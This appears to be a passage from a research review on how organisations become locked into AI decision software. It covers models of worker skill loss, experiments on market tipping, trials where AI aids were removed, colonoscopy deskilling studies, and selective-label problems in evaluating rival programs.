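The person in that model is short-sighted, but *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows that a warning would not be enough to prevent skill loss. Its decision-maker knows exactly how skill will decline and chooses how intensively a worker uses AI (u, from 0 to 1) to maximise the total value of future output.

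Output at any moment is (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u, where S is the worker's skill and u is the share of the time they use AI. The first term is the work the person still does. In the second, α is what the machine contributes regardless of who uses it, βS depends on the user's judgement, and γ reduces the gain as use grows, because people delegate the easiest tasks first. Skill moves towards S̄(1 − u) at a rate κ, where S̄ is the worker's full potential, so a worker who uses AI half the time ends up with half their potential skill.

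Take a tool that helps novices and experts equally (β = 1), with S̄ and γ at 1 and κ at 0.3 a year. Let α be 1, a value invented for this example. Without AI the worker produces 1 unit a year forever. If the worker discounts future output at 10 percent a year, that stream is worth 10. A manager who expects to stay about three years discounts at 33 percent. Each chooses the level of use that is best by their own reckoning:

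| | No AI | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | 0 | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Output just after adoption | 1 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Years until output falls below 1 | – | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Value of the stream to the worker | 10 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

A worker who decides alone how much to use the tool accepts permanently lower output later in return for almost seven years of higher output, and is better off overall. A manager who makes the decision has the worker use the tool about twice as much, and has probably left before output drops below its old level. The worker is still there when it does, and ends up slightly worse off than if the firm had never bought the tool. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for this last case.

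Workers who choose how much to use the machine can't fall into the trap, since they could always choose not to use it. The trap requires someone else to decide, and that person must either have a shorter horizon than the worker or not care what the skill is worth to the worker elsewhere. For example, a programmer in a city with many employers has more to lose from a decline in coding ability than one in a company town. Because the manager in the model already accounts for skill loss, evaluating managers over a longer period would do more than warning them about it.

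The trap does not always produce lock-in. If the firm stops using the tool, the worker regains half the lost skill in about 2.3 years. And when the tool rewards expertise at least as much as it displaces it (β of 1 or more), workers with the same potential converge on the same skill wherever they start. Path dependence can appear when β is well below 1, so that the tool helps weak workers much more than strong ones. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, full potential is 5 and the dividing line is a starting skill of about 1.67. Workers who start below the line use AI heavily and lose all their skill, while those who start above it avoid AI and reach 5. A more impatient manager raises the line, so a worker who would have become an expert under their own choices can lose all their skill under the manager's.

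### When colleagues copy each other

In Lambiotte's model, workers decide whether to use AI by copying colleagues who seem to be doing better. Full expertise is worth 1, and a population of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than that. If people reconsider their choice five times faster than their skills adapt, a population that has lost all its skill returns to unaided work only when the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32. Between those two values, whichever way of working is already established persists.

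Doubling the speed of relearning raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49, while changing the speed of forgetting does not affect it. The speed of forgetting does affect how long a temporary rise in the value of AI must last to cause lock-in. In a version of Lambiotte's model where people occasionally pick a way of working at random, a rise from 0.6 to 1.2 had to last about 16 rounds of reconsidering, or roughly four months if people reconsider once a week.

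The outcome also depends on who holds the remaining skill. Populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill ended in opposite states, depending on whether the skilled people were still working unaided. In one set of simulations, skill held by someone who worked without AI had about three times the influence of the same amount held by an AI user, whose skill kept eroding. This suggests that an office that wants to be able to return to clerks would do better to keep a few of them in full practice than to rely on all of them retaining a little skill.

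Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, also considers whether people check the machine's work. Users range from those who reconstruct every argument to those who accept answers by default. Hila expects users who care most about volume to drift towards default acceptance, because fluent answers hide mistakes and delay their discovery. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by skipping the checks whatever others do, but everyone would be better off if all checked.

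Hila expresses the result by changing Arthur's payoff, in which a technology's value rises with the number of adopters:

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

The payoff of a way of working is P/C + rn, where P is the quality of the results, C the effort they take, n the number of people who work this way and r the gain from each person who does so. Quality falls once use passes some threshold, because errors spread and fewer people can recognise them. Suppose 100 people delegate without checking, with quality 80, effort 40 and r = 0.01. The payoff is 80/40 + 0.01 × 100 = 3. If 200 people delegate and quality drops to 60, the payoff is 60/40 + 0.01 × 200 = 3.5, so delegating has become more attractive although the work is worse. A careful method with quality 90 and effort 60 that nobody else uses has a payoff of only 1.5.

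This outcome follows partly from the formula. Quality can't fall below zero, while the gain from following others grows without limit, so a large enough crowd always outweighs any loss of quality. Hila does not estimate the threshold or any other quantity, and assumes the order of payoffs that makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Hila also allows for better outcomes, such as a lasting minority of users who check, or institutions that require evidence of where results came from.

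### How far skill has to fall

In Huang and Vishnoi's main equations, a person who stops practising eventually loses all skill. That is implausible for most adults in most jobs, and the assumption strongly affects the results. Their general version gives skill a floor. If the machine's skill is 0.6, raising the floor from 0 to 0.4 raises the share at the balance point from one quarter to one half. If the floor is as high as the machine's skill, the person never becomes worse than the machine, and the dependent state no longer sustains itself.

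Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, derive a similar condition for a population. Their model includes a crowding penalty, which lowers the value of AI-assisted work when everyone's output looks alike. If skill can decay to zero without practice and the penalty is moderate, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI reaches 0.925 of the value of expert work and reverses only when it drops to 0.325. If people who stop practising keep 80 percent of their skill, the same penalty removes the lock-in.

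A correct decision on an insurance claim is worth the same however many other offices use the same software, so crowding hardly matters there. Without crowding, and if people rarely switch at random, Frigerio and colleagues' condition implies that both delegating and deciding unaided can sustain themselves when the machine's accuracy lies between what people achieve without practice and what they achieve with full practice. In the earlier example of the insurance office, clerks were 78 percent accurate without practice and 85 percent accurate with full practice, and the software had slipped to 84 percent. When the software was new, at 88 percent, it was more accurate than even fully practised clerks, so practice could not have brought the claims back to them. The loop between skill and delegation therefore causes lock-in only when the machine's accuracy is between those two levels of human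 accuracy, a range that is narrow if people forget little.

### Machines that teach

Another assumption is that people learn nothing from delegated work, though clerks might learn by reading the software's reasons. Huang and Vishnoi test this assumption by letting the machine's output pull the person's skill towards the machine's. With a decay strength of 2 and a pull half as strong, a person who delegates everything to a machine of skill 0.6 keeps a skill of 0.2 instead of zero. The dependent state still exists, but it is less severe. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) is more pessimistic. It treats the machine's help and the user's effort as perfect substitutes, so more help always means less effort, and the long-run distribution of skill shifts downwards.

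Whether this assumption holds can depend heavily on how people use the machine. In *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), 60 people learned racing and parallel parking in a driving simulator. Some had steering assistance that nudged them towards situations from which they could learn the most. Their unaided skill improved by up to seven times as much as with standard assistance, and they had half as many collisions as people who practised with no help. Clerks who only approve recommendations are closer to the drivers with standard assistance. Their office could change that by asking them to write down their own decision first, as Caosun and Aral also suggest, though this would slow the work somewhat.

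### Whether the lost skill is still needed

The models treat any loss of unaided skill as a cost, or at least as a risk, but many skills have become obsolete without anyone regretting it. If a machine will always do a job better than the best-trained person could, practice has no value except to people who enjoy the work. Huang and Vishnoi exclude this case by assuming that the person can always reach perfection and the machine can't. In Caosun and Aral's model, when the machine's output alone exceeds a worker's full potential, the best policy can be to automate completely and let the skill go. They give data entry and templated letters as examples. These examples, like their examples of harmful adoption such as entry-level financial analysis, are illustrations and not measurements.

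Keeping a skill only for emergencies may not be worth much either. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a more reliable machine reduces both the need for human skill and the opportunities to preserve it. Suppose the insurance office's software is down for 1 percent of the year, which affects 100 claims. Clerks who get 78 percent right instead of 85 would make 7 more errors on those claims, whereas the software prevented 300 errors a year when it was new. Keeping clerks in practice only to cover outages would probably waste money.

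The objection is weaker when people still have to judge the machine's work, because they use the skill every day and a decline in it makes the whole system worse. It is also weaker when conditions may change permanently, as they did in the insurance office. New skills could offset some of the loss. Caosun and Aral concede that a programmer who loses fluency in a language may get better at designing systems, and that their model leaves out such gains. So whether skill loss is harmful depends on the particular skill, and answering that with any of these models requires facts about the job.

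### How little of this rests on data

The thresholds of one third and one quarter follow from a decay strength of 2, but nobody has measured the decay strength. With a strength of 0.5, they would be about 67 and 57 percent. The same uncertainty affects the advice to keep some work for people. If the clerks in the earlier example decide a tenth of the claims unaided, Huang and Vishnoi's formula for a fixed share predicts a long-run skill of 0.05 with a decay strength of 2 and 0.69 with a strength of 0.05. Their only calibration uses four periods of made-up data to illustrate the calculation.

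Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, made a rare attempt to fit such a model to real results. They estimated how fast people lose skill in four settings:

| Setting | Estimated rate of skill loss |
|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 0.047 per session |
| Doctors doing colonoscopies with AI | 0.02 per week |
| Spatial memory of GPS users | 0.01 per month |
| Airline pilots' cognitive skills | 0.002 per month |

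Each estimate comes from a single measurement, so almost any formula with an adjustable rate would have fitted equally well. The estimate for pilots equates a 38 percent failure rate on a test with a 38 percent loss of skill. Park and colleagues say the rates span a factor of about 25, but that compares a rate per 90-minute session with a rate per month.

One study fitted a model of skill loss to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. Three parameters accounted for about 95 percent of the variation. But people with internet access do not necessarily delegate mathematics to a machine, and anything else that changed steadily over those two decades could produce a similar fit. The study's most striking result, that human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85 percent of expert performance, comes from simulations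 with assumed settings.

The models also differ on recovery, which matters most for lock-in to automation. Park and colleagues assume that people need existing skill in order to learn, so someone who has lost nearly all of it hardly recovers, even without the machine. Caosun and Aral assume that recovery is fastest when the most skill is missing. At their rate of 0.3 a year, a worker would take 2.3 years to recover from 1 percent of potential skill to 50 percent, and 2.0 years from 10 percent.

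Huang and Vishnoi describe a proper test of the model. Researchers would record how much each person delegates and give each person randomly chosen tasks to do without the machine, because the tasks people choose to do themselves are not a fair sample. It would count against the model if people on opposite sides of the estimated boundary ended up with similar skill, or if a better machine did not lower the boundary. An insurance office could collect such data by withholding the software's recommendation on a few randomly chosen claims each week.

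## Experiments on market tipping and on skill loss

Researchers can test two parts of the lock-in argument by experiment. The first is tipping, in which buyers gather around a single product, possibly a worse one, because others already use it. The second is skill loss, in which people who have worked with a machine do worse when they lose it. Economists have mostly studied tipping with games and artificial markets, while education researchers, psychologists and doctors have studied skill loss.

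### Four players and two platforms

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, looked for lock-in using laboratory markets of four people, two each of two types, like buyers and sellers. In each period, all four simultaneously chose one of two trading platforms and paid its access fee. Players earned more when more people of the opposite type chose the same platform, and less when the other person of their own type did. Each market ran for fifteen periods, with only one platform open for the first five. In many markets, that platform was the worse one.

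*More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) quotes the researchers' summary, which reports that none of the sixty markets got stuck on the worse platform. This held whether the worse platform was cheaper or more expensive to join.

The payoffs help explain why. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with Norwegian students and published the payoffs. This table shows the payoffs for one version of the game, in points per period after the access fee.

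| Where the four players are | Each player on the better platform earns | Each player on the worse platform earns |
|---|---|---|
| All on the worse platform | – | 7 |
| One has moved to the better platform | 1 | 8 (same type as the mover) or 2 (opposite type) |
| One of each type has moved | 7 | 5 |
| All on the better platform | 9 | – |

A player who moves alone loses 6 points in that period. But a buyer and a seller who move together lose nothing, and the two who stay behind drop from 7 points to 5, then can reach 9 by following together. So two people moving at about the same time are enough for an escape, and all four know the payoffs that make it worthwhile. They have ten periods to try, and a player whose attempt fails loses one period's earnings.

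Real buyers can rarely switch as easily as the players did. An adopter in Arthur's model chooses once and keeps the choice. An insurance office doesn't know how good a rival program would be if hundreds of offices used it, can't arrange for them all to move together, and must pay for a new link to its payments department before it gains anything. Bozzo (2009) objected on an economics blog that the experiment lacked increasing returns in David's sense, so it was unsurprising that the players escaped. In the game, a platform's value depends only on who is using it now, whereas each typist who learned QWERTY added lasting value to it.

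Heggedal and Helland then changed a single payoff in each version of the game. In the table, when one player leaves the worse platform, the remaining player of the same type has no competitor for the two players of the opposite type and earns 8 points. They raised this to 19, as if the only remaining seller could charge monopoly prices. In the last of the three markets that each student played, the better platform's average share was 97 percent with the original payoffs and 36 percent with the raised one. In theory the change shouldn't matter, because the player who left is earning 1 point and would do better to come back.

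A head start also affected market share. When the version shown in the table was run with the raised payoff, the better platform averaged a 51 percent share in markets where it opened first and 24 percent where the worse platform did. Heggedal and Helland do not regard these as QWERTY outcomes, because the groups never settled on the worse platform. Players switched platforms between periods 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs.

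Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, also found that markets tip to the more efficient platform when the platforms differ mainly in quality. However, Heggedal and Helland point out that the better platform in those experiments held only 50 to 60 percent of the market when the worse one was the safer choice for a player unsure what the others would do.

These results are good evidence that people in small groups who can switch freely seldom stay with an option they can all see is worse. They are much weaker evidence about markets where buyers are unsure of quality, as they usually are before buying a decision system.

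### The same music market eight times

Buyers who can't judge quality in advance often look at what others have bought. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured this effect in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to any of 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split among eight "worlds", which all started with no downloads and developed separately, and they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

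This let the researchers compare eight histories of the same market. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no download counts.

In every world, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between groups of independent listeners. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of downloads instead of in random positions on a grid, which made the counts more prominent. This increased both the inequality in popularity and the differences between worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

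That is roughly the pattern in Arthur's model, where a large advantage decides the outcome and a moderate one leaves much to luck, but the cause is different. Downloads only influenced what people tried and expected to like, and did not make a song better for the next listener. An office manager who chooses claims software by looking at a supplier's list of existing customers can be influenced the same way, even if those customers' use of the software does not improve it.

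The experiment tested how a lead arises but not how hard it is to undo. Participants took part only once and had no earlier choice to abandon, so the experiment could not measure how many worlds got stuck. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

### Trials that take the aid away

In trials of skill loss, researchers usually give an AI aid to a randomly chosen group, take it away after a while, and test everyone without it.

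Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and the students then practised it. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a chat assistant based on GPT-4, much like ChatGPT, and others had a tutor version that contained the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers. The students then took an exam without any help, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

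During practice, students with the chat assistant scored 48 percent higher than those with books, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the chat group scored 17 percent lower than the book group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the book group. The percentages look large partly because scores were low. In the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the book group averaged 32 out of 100 in the exam, and the chat group scored 5.4 points less, or about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely students' scores differ). Students in the chat group did not think they had learned less.

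The trial also provides evidence on automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked. The chat assistant was right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. By their estimates, students using it scored about 36 points higher than the book group on problems where it never made a mistake, and about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Many students therefore seem to have copied wrong answers when they would have done better on their own. These mistakes had little clear effect on the exam, and the researchers attribute the lower exam scores mainly to students using the assistant as a "crutch" instead of working through the problems.

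Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers, on a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for anything, including complete code, during two tasks with a 35-minute limit, but they were not significantly faster than the others. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the group without it 67 percent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check a machine's work.

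Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions to see how people had used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent, close to the group without AI. The groups were small, and the programmers chose how to work, so differences in ability or curiosity could explain part of the gap.

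Finding people willing to work without AI was difficult. In an early pilot, 35 percent of the programmers in the comparison group used AI anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter instructions. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and record participants' screens.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with 1,222 people in total, in which they removed an AI assistant without warning. In one, people worked on twelve fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and were then given three more to solve without help. Those who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of the last three and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

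This trial excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, a flawed check because weak participants could pass it by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers repeated the trial with a test before the assistant appeared, the gap narrowed to 71 percent with the assistant against 77 percent without it, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the repeat, 61 percent of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and the people who said this solved only 65 percent of the last three problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as those who never had an assistant. A further trial, on reading comprehension, produced a similar pattern.

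| Trial | People | Time with the aid | Unaided score after using the aid | Unaided score of comparison group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, chat assistant | Nearly 1,000 in three groups | Part of four 90-minute sessions | 27 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 0.2 |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | As above | As above | 32 of 100 | 32 of 100 | About 0 |
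| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Up to 35 minutes | 50% | 67% | 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 305 | Under 15 minutes | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions repeated | 585 | Under 15 minutes | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |

The trial with the fewest people found the largest effect, and small trials often overestimate effects. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot study, with 20 people, found a difference of 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice that of the main study. The two largest samples both suggest an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations.

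Better AI models would not necessarily remove the effect. GPT-4 made many more mistakes in school mathematics in 2023 than current models do, but Liu and colleagues had given their assistant the correct solutions, and people still did worse without it.

These trials mostly measure people's failure to learn a skill rather than the loss of one they already had. They therefore apply better to a clerk who joins the insurance office in its fourth year with the software than to the clerks who were there at the start. Liu and colleagues' participants could already do simple fractions, but they would not have forgotten them in ten minutes. Their lower scores probably came from less practice on the harder problems, or from less effort, since they were paid the same regardless of how many they got right.

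Some trials have found neither a loss nor a lasting gain in skill. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's office writing, and one by Wiles and colleagues in which it helped consultants without technical training do data science. In both, the improvement disappeared when people worked without AI.

### Trials in which people learned more

AI can also improve unaided performance. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes an experiment with 274 people in which help written by ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17 percent in mathematics, compared with 1.85 percent for people who got no help. The gains were somewhat larger than those from help written by human tutors, but that difference could have been chance.

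In a trial with 770 students from ten high schools in Taipei, everyone had an AI tutor during a five-month Python course. An algorithm chose problems of a suitable difficulty for some students, while the others worked through a fixed sequence. The students with tailored problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, they had also practised for about twice as long, and beginners benefited more than students who already knew some Python. Because every student had the tutor, the trial can't show whether having one was better than having none.

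In Taipei, the better results came with more practice. The trial at a high school in Turkey is stronger evidence that design matters, because the researchers assigned the two versions of GPT-4 at random. The tutor avoided the loss of skill, but unlike the chat assistant, it had the correct solutions and gave students hints instead of showing them those solutions. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of hints.

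### Doctors and pilots with skills to lose

Evidence about experienced workers is scarcer and mostly not randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after using it. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They counted only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

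Nineteen experienced doctors carried out these 1,443 examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients.

The patients, the season or other conditions at the centres may have differed between the two periods, which weakens the comparison. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but the plausible range for its size is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026), a commentary, also advises caution about the finding.

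Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

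| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after the AI than before it, five did better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing of the tests explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the loss fades soon after doctors stop using AI, it would be a nuisance during an outage but would do little to prevent a return to unaided work.

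The Norwegian study is a weak test of lock-in, though, because the experienced doctors gained nothing from using the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it. A modest loss of skill also remains possible. The experienced doctors' estimated odds of finding a polyp after using the AI were 0.93 times their odds before, but the data are compatible with 0.76 to 1.12. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could hide a loss, and three of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

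Two other colonoscopy studies suggest that doctors' skills hold steady or improve with AI. Pedersen and colleagues report that Okumura and colleagues saw no decline in unaided detection over three years after AI arrived, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it. They compared only six doctors, too few to rule out differences in talent.

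Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended using autopilot less because pilots relied on it too much. In a study published in 2014, the NASA researcher Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots mostly controlled the aircraft well by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Nobody had tested the same pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the study can't measure how much skill they had lost. But it is a reason not to judge unaided skill by routine tasks alone, since clerks might still fill in a claim form correctly after losing the judgement that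 difficult claims require.

### An experiment that nobody has run

None of these experiments tracks skill, data and the decision to switch together. In the trials that removed an AI aid, the researchers decided when to remove it, so participants never had to choose between keeping it and working without it, as an organisation considering leaving must. Hossain and Morgan's players could leave a platform whenever they liked, but they had no skill to lose, and the platforms did not improve with use. None of the researchers gave a system's records to one supplier and withheld them from another to see which kept its customers.

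In a fuller experiment, researchers could recruit several dozen insurance offices and randomly give some of them claims software. Some of the offices with software would have their clerks decide a tenth of the claims alone, and the others would use the software for every claim. Only some suppliers would receive their customers' claims records. Clerks in every office would regularly decide a few randomly chosen claims unaided. After three or four years, the researchers would offer the offices a better rival program, or let the original software become less accurate, and record which offices stopped using the original, how long that took and what it cost.

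This design would also let offices change how much they delegate as they see the results. This feedback produces lock-in in Huang and Vishnoi's model, but the trials that removed an aid were too short to test it.

Practical obstacles help explain why nobody has done this. Suppliers update their software often, so the offices would not be using the same system throughout. Small differences also take many cases to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in clerks' accuracy from 85 to 78 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 480 claims from each period that clerks decided without the software. Detecting a three-point lead, such as 88 percent for the software against 85 percent for the clerks, would take about 2,000 claims decided by each, so an office with 10,000 claims a year would have to leave a fifth of them to its clerks. Few offices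 would do that just to check, so an office could easily miss when its software stopped being better than its clerks.

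## Records that only the system in use can learn from

The records of an insurance office's software can be a poor guide to how well a rival program or a person would have done, because the results depend on what the software decided. This can limit their use as a cheaper alternative to a trial in which clerks decide thousands of claims, even though they already contain every decision and many of the results.

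### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a bank turns down a loan application, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the outcome, or label, is known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that if a judge at a bail hearing keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have failed to appear or committed another crime. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, for which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 1983 article by Begg and Greenes. Doctors can misjudge a diagnostic test if they find out who has the disease only among patients they chose to examine further.

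In an invented example, a bank's program approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 540 repaid and 60 defaulted. A rival program would have approved 500 of those 600, of whom 475 repaid, and refused the other 100, of whom 65 repaid and 35 defaulted. It would also have approved 100 of the 400 people the bank refused. On the 600 applicants whose outcomes the bank knows, the bank's program was right 540 times, or 90 percent, and the rival would have been right 510 times, or 85 percent.

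Now suppose that 80 of the 100 refused applicants whom the rival would approve would have repaid. The rival is right about those 80 and the current program is right about the other 20. The two agree on the remaining 300 refused applicants. Over all 1,000 applicants, the rival makes 30 more correct decisions, so it is three points more accurate, although it looks five points less accurate in the bank's records. The rival is better whenever more than 65 of those 100 would have repaid, but the bank's records don't show how many would have.

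Selective labels do not always make the program in use look better. If the bank compared only repayment rates among approved applicants with known outcomes, the rival would score 95 percent (475 of 500) and the program in use would score 90 percent. But the records are always biased in one way, because a bad approval eventually shows up as a default and a bad refusal never shows up.

Retraining a lending model only on the applicants it approved can make it worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example in which every applicant would repay, and nine-tenths belong to one group and one-tenth to another. The model has a single setting for how strongly it prefers the smaller group. At zero it approves everyone, and at any higher setting it approves only the smaller group. If the lender could see every applicant's outcome,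 retraining would set the preference to zero. But a lender that starts with a slight preference sees outcomes only for the smaller group, all of whom repay, and retraining on those outcomes raises the preference to its maximum.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A program's decision can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a program rates some borrowers as risky, so the bank charges them 20 percent interest, and 15 in 100 default. At 10 percent, only 8 in 100 would have defaulted. A rival program that predicts 8 defaults looks too optimistic in the bank's records, but its forecast would have been correct if the bank had acted on it by charging 10 percent.

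Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of this effect, which they called performative prediction. In their terms, a model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the population that exists while that model is in use:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_PS)

Here θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the population that results from using it. A bank that keeps retraining on complete data reaches a stable point if εβ/γ is below 1. In this ratio, ε measures how strongly people respond to a change of model, β how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data, and γ how steeply the loss rises as the settings move away from their best values. The stable model may differ from the performatively optimal one, which has the lowest average loss on the population that it would itself create. A bank at the stable point has no reason in its own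 data to try the optimal model. Valdrighi and colleagues show that under selective labels, the bank may not even reach the stable point.

People click on a search engine's top result partly because it is at the top, so click records overstate the quality of whatever the engine already ranks first. *An engine not a camera* (2024) examined the effect of position by comparing how often people click on the same Google results when they appear in a different order.

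Analysts can correct for some of these distortions if a program makes some of its choices at random and records how likely each choice was. For example, a claims program might randomly send an inspector to 10 percent of 500 simple claims and 50 percent of 500 complex ones. If inspected claims end up costing $400 on average when simple and $1,000 when complex, the 300 inspected claims average $900. To estimate the average cost under a rival program that would inspect every claim, the analyst counts each inspected simple claim ten times and each inspected complex one twice, which gives $700. If the current program averages $800 per claim, the rival is cheaper, even though the $900 average in the raw records makes it look more expensive.

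When the log omits the probabilities, an outsider can reconstruct them only if the log records everything the program took into account, while the supplier can look them up in its own code.

### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

This kind of correction fails when a program never approves a certain type of case, because the records then contain no outcomes of that type to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail under selective labels even when the records contain every relevant fact. Their remedy fills in some of the missing outcomes using cases where experts consistently make the same decision, so it can't help a rival system whose advantage comes from disagreeing with the experts.

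The most direct remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random. In the loan example, suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $1,000. The two programs would be equally accurate if 65 percent of the people whom only the rival would approve repaid. The bank needs about 72 test loans to such people to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an 80 percent repayment rate from a 65 percent rate at the usual significance level. If 80 percent repay, as the rival predicts, the bank earns roughly $3,000 on the test loans. If only half repay, it loses about $25,000.

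Lending to a random sample of all refused applicants would also help the bank judge any future rival. But this rival would approve only a quarter of them, so the bank would need to make 288 loans. If half of the applicants the rival would refuse default, the test would cost about $73,000. The bank would also have to wait until the loans fall due, and by then the supplier may have replaced both programs. Some decisions can't be tested this way, since a judge can hardly release defendants at random to find out whether they are dangerous.

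It is safer to run the rival in parallel, where it decides every application but nobody acts on its decisions. The office pays for a second licence, a second data link and staff time, but the untested program affects no customers. A parallel run is enough to show which program is better if the outcome becomes known whatever the office decides, as with a forecast of tomorrow's sales. In the loan example, it shows only where the programs disagree, which is on 200 of the 1,000 applicants. The bank already knows the outcomes for 100 of those, so it can limit its test loans to the other 100 and avoid most of the $73,000.

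Differences between human decision-makers can provide some of the same information at no extra cost. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) mentions an evaluation method that uses these differences. If a bank assigns applications to its loan officers at random, a lenient officer's approvals show what happens to people whom a strict officer would have refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) trains a model on the combined records of such decision-makers. A bank that replaces twenty officers with one program loses this variation, because the program applies the same cutoff to everyone, and so loses one of the cheapest ways to check the program.

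Other remedies replace the missing outcomes with estimates. In reject inference, lenders use the behavior of similar approved applicants to predict how refused applicants would have behaved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses this approach and states that the average error over all applicants cannot be calculated from such records without further assumptions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* instead asks doctors to judge how patients would have recovered in cases where treatment decisions left the real outcome unknown, and scores those uncertain cases separately from the certain ones.

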